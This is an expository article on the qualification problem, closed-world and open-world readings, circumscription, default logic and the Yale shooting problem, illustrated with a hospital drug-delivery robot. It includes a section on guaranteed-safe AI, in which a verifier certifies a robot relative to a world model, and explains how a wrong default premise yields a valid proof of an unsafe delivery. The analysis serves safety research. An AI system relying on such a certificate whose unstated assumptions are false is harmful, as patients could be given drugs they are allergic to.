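# The qualification problem and closed-world assumptions in logic-based AI

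## What a formal world model contains and what a proof takes from it

In logic-based artificial intelligence (AI), a designer writes down what is true of a domain as sentences of formal logic, and a program derives from them what will happen and what to do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, set out this approach in 1959, using the problem of getting to the airport as an example. The designer's description is a world model, which lists objects, facts about them, and the actions and events that change those facts.

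No such description covers everything, which gives rise to two long-standing topics in the field. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition on which the success of a real action depends. Under the closed-world assumption, a basic fact counts as false if it can't be proved from the description. Both matter to anyone who proves things about a world model, because the proof depends on what the modeller decided about the things left out.

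In an invented example, a hospital robot carries drugs from the pharmacy to four patients, Ana, Ben, Cora and Dev. The robot must never deliver a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. The hospital's allergy table has one row, which lists Ana as allergic to penicillin. A nurse has interviewed Ana, Ben and Cora about their allergies, but nobody has interviewed Dev. May the robot bring Dev penicillin? The table has no row for either Ben or Dev, but only Ben has been interviewed.

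### Theories, models and entailment

A logical theory is a set of sentences in a formal language. An interpretation fixes which objects exist, which object each name refers to and which relations hold. Logicians call an interpretation a model of the theory if it makes every sentence in the theory true. This term is confusing because a *world model* is the theory itself, a description of the world, while a logician's model is one of the ways the world could be that fit the description. A more detailed description has fewer models.

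The allergy table can be treated as a theory with one sentence, Allergic(Ana, penicillin). Suppose for now that penicillin is the only drug, that there are no patients besides the four named, and that the four names refer to different people. There are then four possible allergies, one per patient. The theory makes Ana's true and leaves the other three open, so it has 2³ = 8 models. Ben is allergic in four of them.

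A theory A *entails* a sentence q if q is true in every model of A. The table entails that Ana is allergic to penicillin. It entails neither that Ben is allergic nor that he isn't.

Entailment in classical logic is monotonic, meaning that if A entails q and B contains every sentence of A, then B also entails q. McCarthy (1980) gives a short argument for this in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. Any model of B makes every sentence of A true, so it is also a model of A, and q holds in it. Extra premises can only rule out models. Provability is monotonic too. Each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a proof from A is also a proof from B.

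This property is useful to a safety engineer because a theorem about the ward still follows from the file whatever anyone later adds to it. But the theorem still follows even if the addition contradicts the old premises. The enlarged theory then has no models, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them, and the theory entails every sentence, including the one that says the robot is safe.

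A mathematical proof has to cover every contingency, whereas someone who accepts an everyday plan accepts some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the example of a trip to the airport. An earthquake, a meteor strike or a highway accident could each ruin the plan, but a sensible traveller ignores the first two and often the third. If the radio then reports an accident on the highway, the traveller gives up the conclusion that the plan will work. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when a new fact can require giving up an earlier conclusion.

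A general way to do this is to select some of a theory's models by a fixed rule and conclude whatever is true in all the selected models, rather than only what is true in every model of the theory. For the allergy table, the rule might be to select the model with the fewest allergies. Of the eight models, that is the one in which only Ana is allergic, so Ben, Cora and Dev are not. If the nurse then adds a row for Dev, the selected model becomes the one in which only Ana and Dev are allergic, which was not selected before, and it no longer follows that Dev has no allergy.

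McCarthy described such conclusions under circumscription, his own method of this kind, as conjectures. The conjecture is that the stated facts include all the relevant ones, and that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from these facts. He wrote that a program could act on the conjecture at once or, more cautiously, first look for facts that might change the plan.

### False unless stated, or unknown unless stated

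For a plain table like this one, selecting the model with the fewest allergies is equivalent to making the closed-world assumption that whatever the table does not state is false. Keeping all eight models gives open-world semantics, under which whatever the table neither states nor rules out is unknown.

Either reading can be reasonable. The standard illustration of the closed one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is a query about direct flights from Detroit to Bologna. The system finds no such flight in its data and answers no, which is reasonable if the data cover every flight. An allergy table differs because a row appears in it only after somebody has asked the patient. Ben was interviewed and still has a blank, whereas Dev has a blank because nobody has interviewed him.

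So the closed reading is probably right about Ben, but it is a guess about Dev. The open reading avoids the guess, but a robot that required a proof of safety before each delivery would then refuse penicillin to Ben and Cora as well as to Dev. The interviews seem to justify an intermediate reading, which rules out the models in which Ben or Cora is allergic and keeps both possibilities for Dev, leaving two of the eight models. To arrive at this reading, the modeller needs to know how the hospital fills in the table as well as what the table contains.

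### Actions, preconditions and effects

A model for a robot that moves things around has to represent time, unlike a table of allergies. Thielscher's *Challenges for Action Theories* illustrates this with a light switch. Suppose a modeller writes that toggling a switch makes it open if it is closed and closed if it is open, without distinguishing before from after. Once someone toggles a switch, the theory entails that the switch is both open and not open. The theory is then contradictory, so every statement follows from it.

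*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) presents a formalism now known as the situation calculus. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. The universe is too large to describe completely, so the modeller only gives facts about a situation. A *fluent* is a function of situations, and its value is usually true or false. For example, "it is raining at place x" is true in some situations and false in others. The function *result* takes a person, an action and a situation and returns the situation that the action produces. In one of the paper's axioms, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key.

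A delivery by the robot looks much the same (leaving out the robot's name, as there is only one robot):

AtBed(p, s) ∧ InTray(d, s) → Received(p, d, result(deliver(d, p), s))

If the robot is at patient p's bed in situation s, and drug d is in its tray, then p has received d in the situation after the delivery. The conditions after "if" are the action's preconditions, and the statement after "then" is its effect. A plan is a sequence of such actions, and a proof that the plan works derives the goal for the situation after the last action.

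The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conventions for an action whose precondition fails. Either the action has no resulting situation, or it has one but the theory doesn't restrict what holds in it. The choice can decide whether a safety proof succeeds. Under the first convention, a claim about every situation the robot can reach holds trivially, because there is no resulting situation to check. Under the second, the claim is unprovable. With an added rule that things stay as they are by default, the theory implies that a failed delivery changes nothing, which is quite possibly false if the robot has jammed at the wrong bed with its tray open. The same entry criticises standard formalisms for failing to distinguish actions that nobody could even attempt (boarding a plane in London while in Sydney) from actions that somebody can attempt and fail at.

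Three problems come up whenever anyone writes axioms of this kind:

- The **frame problem** is the difficulty of stating concisely what an action leaves unchanged.
- The **ramification problem** is the difficulty of accounting for an action's indirect effects, which come about through laws that link one fluent to another.
- The **qualification problem**, in the wording of Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, is that it is "difficult or impossible to specify in advance all the preconditions" of an action.

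McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem in their telephone example. They wanted to prove that a caller who looks up a number and dials it ends up in conversation, but their premises didn't establish that the other person was still at home, or that the caller still had a telephone, after the caller had consulted the phone book. Similarly, the robot's modeller needs the theory to entail that Ana is still in her bed when the robot arrives from the pharmacy. The drug in the tray moves with the robot, which is a ramification of the drive. The qualification problem arises because the drive also requires a working lift, a charged battery, a dry floor and so on.

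The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", while the encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI reports relatively little work on the qualification problem for actions. The technical frame problem is mostly about writing down briefly what the modeller already believes. Safety proofs have a greater need for progress on the qualification problem, because it concerns conditions the modeller may never have thought of.

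### A guarantee relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with a safety guarantee in this logical sense. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world outside it. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the strictest case the certificate is a formal proof; weaker versions give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. Without a world model, the verifier could only check relations between the system's inputs and outputs, not what those outputs cause.

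The robot's specification could require that, for every patient p, drug d and situation s that the robot can bring about, if Received(p, d, s), then not Allergic(p, d). A safety guarantee is a proof, using premises from the world model, that the robot's program meets this specification.

Suppose the modeller has chosen the closed-world reading, and a doctor orders penicillin for Dev. The table has no row for Dev, so under that reading he is not allergic. Delivering the drug therefore satisfies the specification, and the verifier certifies it. The proof is valid, but if Dev is in fact allergic, the robot will break the rule on its next round.

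Even a perfect verifier could not have caught this. The proof shows that the specification holds in every model of the theory, so it applies to the real ward only if the ward is one of those models. No derivation from the theory can settle whether it is. The modeller could add the sentence "the allergy table is complete", but that is another premise that may be false of the ward, and the proof goes through either way. Someone has to ask Dev whether the table is complete.

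Dalrymple and colleagues grant that a world model's assumptions could be wrong, but argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They don't require the model to be complete. It should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many outcomes rather than too few. They also want it to represent its own uncertainty. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof does not supply the value of ε, but if it is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000.

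Stating premises explicitly makes false ones easier to find, but defaults weaken this advantage (and whether the scheme can work for very general AI systems is disputed). The rule "false unless stated" is a single line in the file, but it generates the premise that Dev is not allergic to penicillin, and a similar premise for every other drug in the pharmacy. None of these premises is written down, so an auditor who reads the whole world model line by line won't see them.

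The modeller therefore has a series of decisions to make about what the file leaves out, roughly in this order:

1. Which preconditions of a delivery to write down, given that the list has no natural end (McCarthy made the point with a puzzle about crossing a river).
2. Whether to assume that obstacles nobody has listed are absent.
3. How to state what each action changes, directly and indirectly, and that the rest stays as it was.
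4. What a missing row in the allergy table means.
5. For which parts of the records to declare the information complete, such as the allergies of patients whom the nurse has interviewed.
6. Whether to adopt a medical ontology, a shared logical vocabulary of classes and relations, whose usual semantics leaves unstated facts unknown.
7. How to answer a query when a row exists but a value in it is unknown, say a recorded allergy to an unidentified drug.
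8. Whether there may be patients or drugs that nobody has listed, and whether two names may belong to one person.
9. Where to give up defaults and instead prove safety for everything that might happen within some bound.
10. Which assumptions to check on the ward itself, before the robot starts and while it runs.
11. Whether the resulting world model is good enough to carry the guarantee that somebody wants to rest on it.

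## Listing what an action needs

The delivery axiom has two preconditions, that the robot is at the patient's bed and that the drug is in its tray. To test whether these are enough, the modeller looks for a situation in which both hold and the patient still doesn't get the drug. The lid of the tray might jam, for example, so the modeller adds a condition that the lid is free and looks again. Ana might be in the bathroom, or asleep. With these gaps closed, the axiom becomes:

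AtBed(p, s) ∧ InTray(d, s) ∧ LidFree(s) ∧ InBed(p, s) ∧ Awake(p, s) → Received(p, d, result(deliver(d, p), s))

But Ana's hands might be bandaged, or the robot might have parked on the side of the bed she can't reach, or another patient might take the drug first. The modeller can easily add each missing condition once somebody has thought of it, but never learns whether the list is complete.

A longer list also makes the axiom harder to use. A planner must establish every condition on the left before it can conclude that Ana will receive the drug, and the hospital's records don't show whether she is awake. McCarthy described the same difficulty in *Circumscription*, using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. He wrote that further qualifications would make the rule "almost impossible to apply", and that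 anyone could still think of requirements it left out. This is the qualification problem, which he said arose as soon as he tried to express common-sense knowledge in logic.

### The river puzzle

McCarthy's main example, in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. How can all six get across?

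The computer scientist Saul Amarel had described each state of the puzzle by three numbers: the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution is:

331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000

First a missionary and a cannibal row over, which leaves two of each and no boat on the starting bank. Then the missionary rows back, which gives 321, meaning three missionaries, two cannibals and one boat. The full solution takes eleven crossings. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible triples, so a program can easily search them all.

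McCarthy asked whether anyone could deduce this representation from a logical translation of the puzzle's text. One obstacle is that the text leaves out things everybody knows, including that rowing across a river leaves the number of missionaries unchanged, and even that actions change situations. Extra premises could supply this knowledge.

The deduction would still fail, for a reason that McCarthy considered deeper. He imagined posing the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but as the objector points out, it doesn't rule one out either. If the puzzler excludes bridges, the objector proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When the exasperated puzzler gives him the solution, the objector replies that the boat might have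 a leak or no oars. Once the puzzler has dealt with those, the objector says that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

The objector is logically correct. Every sentence of the puzzle is true in a world with a bridge upstream, and also in a world where the boat leaks. Both worlds are therefore models of the text, so the text entails neither that there is no bridge nor that the boat is sound. A leak defeats the claim that the eleven crossings will work. A bridge doesn't affect that claim, but it defeats any proof that six people cannot get across in fewer than eleven trips.

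McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, because people solve the puzzle without being told. He also suspected that the only wording without loopholes would amount to writing out Amarel's representation in English.

He considered a second solution, treating the bridge as merely improbable. He objected that nobody can assign a sensible probability to a bridge in a situation this odd, and that people think of the normal case before they have even listed bridges and sea monsters as possibilities. The first objection is weak on a hospital ward, where staff can count how often lids jam. The second still applies there, because a risk estimate leaves out any failure that nobody listed.

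### Starting an action and succeeding at it

Some preconditions determine whether the robot can begin an action, and others determine whether the action succeeds once begun. The robot can't begin a bedside delivery while it is in the pharmacy. It can begin one while Ana is asleep, but the delivery will fail because she won't take the drug. McCarthy's rowboat conditions concern "successful performance", although having oars is also necessary to start rowing.

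If the modeller forgets a condition for starting an action, the plan contains a step that the robot can't take, and the robot gets stuck where a nurse will probably notice. A forgotten condition for success is harder to spot. The robot opens its lid beside Ana while she is asleep, records that she has had her medicine and drives off. The nurse who reads the record doesn't bring her the dose she missed.

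Suppose the hospital wants a guarantee that the robot will stop when told. The robot can nearly always *try* to brake, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the conditions for success: the command arrives, the brakes grip, the floor is dry, and the load isn't too heavy. If an unlisted condition fails on the ward, the robot may not stop despite the proof, as with the leak in the crossing example.

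The bridge problem also applies to a guarantee that no patient receives a drug they are allergic to. The delivery axiom describes one way a patient can get a drug, and adding preconditions only narrows it. Dev could still take penicillin from an open tray, or a visitor could hand it to him. To prove that nothing harmful happens, the modeller needs a premise that covers all the causes of harm, which no list of delivery preconditions provides.

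The modeller can also write down a precondition that doesn't exist. Suppose the manual forbids opening the lid anywhere but at a bedside, and the modeller records this as a condition for the lid to open, although the latch also works in the corridor. The model then contains no corridor openings, so the proof that nobody gets the wrong drug doesn't cover them. It is easy to confuse "must not" with "cannot" in this way. If the modeller instead forgets a real condition for starting a delivery, the model allows deliveries that could never happen. The proof must also cover these and may fail needlessly, but if it succeeds, the omission has done no harm.

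For the stopping guarantee, adding an unnecessary precondition is less harmful than omitting a real one. If the modeller wrongly believes that the brakes need a battery charge above 20 per cent, the theorem covers fewer situations than it could, but it still holds in those it covers. Whether a modeller should err towards more preconditions or fewer therefore depends on the theorem.

### Where to stop the list

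One option is to keep lengthening the list, using each incident on the ward to identify another condition. Each condition is explicit, so an auditor can question it and a sensor may be able to test it. This works well for common, easily detected failures, but badly for conditions like "Ana is awake", which the robot must establish before every delivery and often can't.

The modeller can also stop listing preconditions and state that the theorem applies only on this ward, on dry floors, with a lid that a technician has serviced this month. McCarthy's charge of cheating doesn't apply here, because he wanted a program that could reason from an ordinary description to a usable model, whereas a hospital mainly needs to know when the proof no longer covers its robot. But somebody has to check that the conditions hold, and they have to be concrete, because "under normal circumstances" leaves the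 list unfinished. The action can also fail when every stated condition holds, since a recently serviced lid can still jam.

The remaining option is a clause meaning "unless something prevents it". McCarthy wrote one for moving a block x onto a block y:

(∀z ¬Prevents(z, move(x, y), s)) → On(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

If nothing prevents moving x onto y, x is on y afterwards. Separate axioms list what prevents the move. One applies if x or y isn't a block, another if either has something on top of it, and another covers blocks that are too heavy. The advantage is that the main axiom never changes. When the hospital discovers a new way for deliveries to fail, the modeller adds one sentence about what prevents them.

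In classical logic, though, nothing follows from this clause until something else establishes that no obstacle exists. McCarthy conceded that, taken literally, it seems only to assert that a tool can be used unless it can't. He valued it because it suggests making a plan to use the tool. To reach a definite conclusion, he used circumscription to conjecture that there are no further obstacles. He acknowledged the drawback that "something wrong with the boat" becomes an object in the theory alongside the boat. But such objects let the theory express sentences such as "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat", and he challenged sceptics to write that one without them.

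The clause is probably the best of these options for everyday planning, since the robot can try the delivery and call a nurse if it fails. A boundary with a list of tested conditions inside it is safer for the stopping guarantee, because a failed stop may leave no time to revise the conjecture.

### Cyc and the long list

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the most determined attempt to write down common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wanted to cure the brittleness of software, its tendency to fail on problems its builders had not foreseen. Lenat (1995) recalled a plan to write a million axioms by hand, so that by the mid-1990s the system would know enough to start learning the rest from text and by machine learning. He and Mary Shepherd started out "knowing we had little chance of success". Some of the axioms are preconditions of the sort the robot needs,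 such as that a person has to be awake to eat.

By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work and produced about 100,000 general concepts and about a million handcrafted axioms, according to the abstract of Lenat's article from that year. Cycorp, which now develops the system, says research spending over the first decade was $100 million. These figures measure effort and size, not the share of any one action's preconditions that the list had captured.

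After four decades of enumeration, Lenat, the project's founder, did not claim completeness and still thought that the rules needed room for exceptions. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) hold that almost everything a person or an AI knows is true only by default. They point out that even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must have exceptions, or infinitely many people would already have been born. Their requirements for a trustworthy AI include withdrawing conclusions when new facts arrive and restricting rules to the contexts where they apply.

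Cyc's approach has not spread widely in AI research. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm" and suggests that this may be because the system is closed. Being closed also makes it hard for outsiders to check how complete Cyc's lists are.

### Preconditions written by language models

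A language model can produce a long list of preconditions in seconds. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how good such lists are. They collected 103 planning domains written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for actions with their preconditions and effects. Six computer science graduates described each domain in English without spelling out the preconditions or effects. Sixteen language models then had to reconstruct 101 of the domains in PDDL, and the other two served as worked examples.

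The researchers scored each list of preconditions against the original file. Precision is the share of the model's conditions that appear in the original, so invented conditions lower it. Recall is the share of the original's conditions that the model found, so missing ones lower it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It hardly distinguishes the two errors: if the original has five conditions, leaving one out gives an F1 of 89 per cent, and listing all five plus an invented one gives 91 per cent.

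The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 per cent on preconditions, and 65.0 after up to three attempts to fix syntax errors. Files with broken syntax apparently count as zero, since no model's score exceeds the share of its files that a standard checker could read. If so, the scores understate the quality of the preconditions in readable files, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 80 per cent before the corrections and about 73 after them. The corrections then raised its overall score only by making more files readable.

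*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) achieved a larger improvement on the same test by adding an agent that searches the web for missing background knowledge and others that try out the finished model. With GPT-4.1-mini, the precondition score rose from 33.9 to 63.7 per cent. Most of this gain again came from an increase in the share of readable files, from 45.5 to 93.1 per cent.

Hu, Chen and colleagues checked the errors of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by hand to separate missing preconditions from invented ones. Of 91 samples with errors of meaning, about 30 per cent had missing or incorrect preconditions and 11 per cent had superfluous ones. A second language model would not have helped much in finding them, since in a preliminary trial a model asked to detect errors of meaning was right 55 per cent of the time and caught 45 per cent of the faulty files.

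Even a perfect score on this test would not mean that a model had solved the qualification problem, because each original file contains only a finite list of conditions that somebody chose to include. In one file, a robot can unlock a door if it stands next to the door and holds a key of the right shape. The file doesn't require that the key be unbent or that the lock be free of rust. A language model would lose points for adding those conditions, although they matter for a real door.

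Karpodinis and Kalles (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning*, extracted preconditions less directly. They described the equipment of a virtual teaching laboratory, listing each object's possible states and actions but no preconditions. For each object, a language model then generated 250 examples, each giving a state, an action, the resulting state and a judgment of whether the action was valid. A condition counts as required if it holds in nearly all the valid examples. The rule requiring it is strong if the examples also rule out the alternatives, and weak otherwise.

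For drawing water with an electronic pipette, the method found that the bottle must be open and the pipette switched on and empty. Of the 75 rules it produced for six objects, 41 were weak, including 26 of the 31 for a magnetic stirrer. In 13 of 20 examples, the language model also made up a restriction that a pipette can't pour water into a flask that already contains some. Pooling the examples removed this restriction from the final rules for pouring.

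In a small test of these rules, the researchers put six steps of a 30-step procedure out of order and used the rules to repair it. They matched rules to steps by hand, and the repair raised the longest correctly ordered subsequence from 24 steps to 28. The method can only find preconditions among the properties that the designer listed. If the description has no entry for a cracked flask, no number of examples will produce the condition that the flask is intact.

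Language models also make mistakes with preconditions they have been given. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) supplies the preconditions and effects of every action in plain English. A language model extracts the starting state and the sequence of actions from a question, checks and carries out one action at a time, and answers from the final state. Wu and Liu tested the system with three language models on 14 domains from three benchmarks. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether an action could be carried out rose from 76 to 95 per cent in a satellite domain and from 69 to 95 per cent in a grid domain, but fell from 98 to 92 per cent in a warehouse domain.

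In some of the remaining errors, the language model failed to identify a precondition as satisfied. In others, it added preconditions of its own and rejected actions that were possible, which GPT-4o-mini did especially often. Wu and Liu link both kinds of error to the qualification problem but don't count them. The link is loose, because the models were given a complete list of preconditions and only had to apply it.

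An added precondition can help a planner by leaving fewer options to search. In an example from *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), conventional planners took 50 to 55 seconds to find a seven-step plan, but became fast once they had a few preconditions from a language model. However, if those preconditions rule out actions the robot can actually take, a proof that nothing harmful happens should not rely on them.

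Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Two tests from 2026 cover newer models, though they grade whole plans rather than preconditions. In *MA-Bench* (2026), sixteen models failed 54 per cent of the items that their operational plans should have contained, and 60 per cent of those failures were omissions. The models failed 42 per cent of the items stated in the source material and 67 per cent of those they had to infer. *PlanningBench* (2026) found fewer omissions, which made up between 4 and 20 per cent of each model's errors of meaning, while wrong calculations and assignments made up at least 61 per cent. Part of the difference arises because *PlanningBench* assigns each failed answer a single main error, whereas *MA-Bench* grades every item. The gap between stated and inferred items in *MA-Bench* is more worrying for a modeller, because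 the preconditions missing from a world model are mostly ones that nobody has stated.

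## Assuming that unlisted obstacles are absent

A rule containing "unless something prevents it" is useful only if the theory can conclude that nothing does. Modellers usually write such rules with an abnormality predicate, Ab, which is true wherever something is out of order. Suppose the robot's tray sits in a drawer that slides out at the bedside:

AtBed(p, s) ∧ InTray(d, s) ∧ ¬Ab(s) → Received(p, d, result(deliver(d, p), s))

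Jammed(s) → Ab(s)

Here Ab(s) means that something is wrong with deliveries in situation s, such as a jammed drawer. The modeller can add a flat battery or a sleeping patient in the same way. To conclude that a delivery succeeds, the modeller still needs a rule that discards the models containing unlisted obstacles.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's rule is circumscription. Write A(Ab) for the sentences that list the obstacles, and A(Φ) for the same sentences with another predicate Φ in place of Ab. Circumscribing Ab adds the following premise for every Φ that the language can express:

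A(Φ) ∧ ∀s (Φ(s) → Ab(s)) → ∀s (Ab(s) → Φ(s))

If Φ satisfies the same facts as Ab, and Ab holds wherever Φ does, then Φ holds wherever Ab does. In other words, no strictly smaller predicate satisfies the facts. Second-order logic, which can quantify over predicates, needs only one sentence for this:

A(Ab) ∧ ¬∃Φ (A(Φ) ∧ Φ < Ab)

A model is minimal in Ab if no other model with the same objects and the same other relations makes Ab true in strictly fewer cases. McCarthy proved that everything derivable by circumscription is true in all the minimal models.

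For the drawer, A(Ab) is the single sentence Jammed(s) → Ab(s). Let Φ be Jammed. Then A(Φ) is "if jammed, then jammed", which is trivially true, and A(Ab) already states that Ab holds wherever Jammed does. It follows that Ab(s) → Jammed(s), so a jam is the only possible obstacle. The modeller next circumscribes Jammed in the reports about the drawer. There are no reports so far, so Φ can be false everywhere, which implies that the drawer is never jammed. If the robot is at Ana's bed in situation S0 with paracetamol in its tray, the theory now implies that a delivery will succeed.

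A nurse then reports that the drawer is jammed in S0. Jammed can no longer be false in every situation, so the earlier derivation fails. Ab(S0) follows, the delivery rule doesn't apply, and the theory now implies neither that Ana will receive her paracetamol nor that she won't. Circumscribing Jammed again makes S0 the only situation with a jam, which oddly implies that the drawer will no longer be jammed after the robot's next action. To avoid this, the modeller has to state that jams persist.

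In McCarthy's block-moving example, after circumscribing Prevents, the program still had to show that none of the listed obstacles was present, partly by further circumscriptions. He warned that the truth of the result depends on how well the program has searched for relevant statements. Later versions of circumscription let the other predicates vary while minimising Ab, so one minimisation would be enough for the drawer.

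Circumscription can also imply more than a modeller expects. From "A is a block or B is a block", McCarthy derived that either A is the only block or B is. Similarly, if a technician reports that the drawer or the battery is faulty, circumscribing faults implies that exactly one of them is. If someone then finds that the battery is flat, it follows that the drawer is not faulty, even though nobody has checked it.

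McCarthy pointed out that the results also depend on which predicates the modeller uses. Minimising Faulty implies that every unmentioned drawer works, but if the modeller minimises Working instead, those drawers are all presumed broken.

### Default rules

Raymond Reiter's default logic, which also dates from 1980, leaves the facts alone and adds rules of the form

α : Mβ / γ

meaning "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, then believe γ". For the drawer, the rule ": M¬Ab(s) / ¬Ab(s)" permits the conclusion that nothing is wrong in s whenever that is consistent with everything else. An extension is a smallest set of beliefs that contains the facts, includes all their logical consequences and obeys the default rules.

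Default rules can conflict, as in the example of Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, in Hanks and McDermott's *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986). If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans by default are not, he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. Reiter thought of default reasoning as selecting one extension and working within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott instead accept a conclusion only if it is in every extension. Their policy is better for a safety proof because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of extension.

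Default rules are less general than circumscription in one respect. If the default is that one block is not on another, a program can conclude that a given block isn't on A. According to McCarthy, it needs a separate default to conclude that there are no blocks on A. This difference matters for safety specifications, which are mostly about all patients and all drugs.

However, default rules can express a kind of caution that circumscription handles less well. McCarthy's example was "if a train may be on the tracks, it is unsafe to cross them". Someone hurrying to catch a train on the far side should take the bridge, but shouldn't conclude that the train is already there and give up. A hospital could adopt the rule that if a patient may be allergic to a drug, giving it to that patient is unsafe. The rule blocks penicillin for Dev without implying that he is allergic.

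### The Yale shooting problem

Minimising abnormality looked like a solution to the frame problem as well. McCarthy proposed that every fact should persist through every event unless something is abnormal, with as few abnormalities as possible. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested this on a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. They used four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the initial situation, S0.
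2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the person dead, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person's staying alive.
4. A fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. The axioms give no reason to think that waiting is abnormal, so the gun should still be loaded in S2 and the person should be dead in S3.

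Without minimisation, the axioms don't settle what happens in S2 or S3. Every model contains at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it is not, it has become unloaded during the wait, and axiom 4 makes the wait abnormal. A model with only one abnormality is therefore minimal, and there are two such models:

| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | Only abnormality |
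|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | loaded, alive | loaded, alive | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unloaded-gun model | loaded, alive | unloaded, alive | alive | the wait unloads the gun |

Circumscription prefers one model to another only if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. Here each model has one abnormality that the other lacks, so neither is preferred. We can therefore conclude only a statement such as "alive or dead" about the person in S3. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and again when they represented time differently.

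A reader of the story works forwards, assuming at each step that nothing unusual happens, and concludes that the person dies. The unloaded-gun model comes from working backwards. If the shot is normal, the person survives, so the gun was not loaded and something abnormal happened during the wait. Hanks and McDermott called the intended models "chronologically minimal", a term they took from Yoav Shoham, meaning that abnormalities occur as late as possible. The published versions of circumscription and default logic could not express this preference.

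Vladimir Lifschitz devised an extension of circumscription that could express a preference for abnormalities that occur late. Hanks and McDermott replied that this preference was then the real theory of reasoning, and that the circumscription axiom merely restated it. They have a point, because the modeller has to justify the preference on other grounds, and it can be wrong. For example, they noted that if several years pass between loading a gun and firing it, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

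The paper won an award at a leading AI conference, and a revised version appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). It drew so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could add. They proposed that a situation's abnormality should not depend on how the situation arose. Successor-state axioms later let researchers state what stays the same without minimising anything.

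The practical danger depends on how a program uses the minimal models. Suppose the robot loads penicillin, waits in the corridor and delivers it to Dev. McCarthy's persistence rule allows a minimal model in which the drug vanishes from the tray during the wait. A program that requires a conclusion to hold in all minimal models can prove neither that Dev receives the penicillin nor that he doesn't. A program that uses the first minimal model it finds might use the one in which the drug vanishes and certify the delivery as harmless.

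### A potato in the tailpipe

A similar problem affects obstacles to actions. In an example usually credited to McCarthy, drivers start their cars without checking for a potato in the tailpipe, although one would stop the engine from starting. If a clear tailpipe were an ordinary precondition, the driver would have to check it before every trip. Thielscher (1996) points out in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* that even checking wouldn't be enough, because the pipe might become clogged while the driver walks round to the door. It seems better to treat the potato as an abnormality and assume that it is absent.

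Suppose someone puts a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Nothing suggests that the potato will be hard to insert, so it should go in and the engine should fail to start. But in another minimal model, something abnormal stops the person from inserting the potato (perhaps it is too heavy), so the tailpipe stays clear and the engine starts. Minimisation counts an obstacle to inserting the potato as no worse than one to starting the engine, although only the engine's failure has a cause.

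Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* credits Lifschitz with discovering these anomalous models in 1987. It gives the example of a robot that has glue and can either move block A or glue it to the table. Gluing the block should succeed and make it immovable afterwards. But minimising all the obstacles together also permits models in which, for no reason, the block was stuck from the start, the gripper was broken, or the glue was unusable. Each action is impossible in at least one minimal model, so a planner that needs certainty can't do anything.

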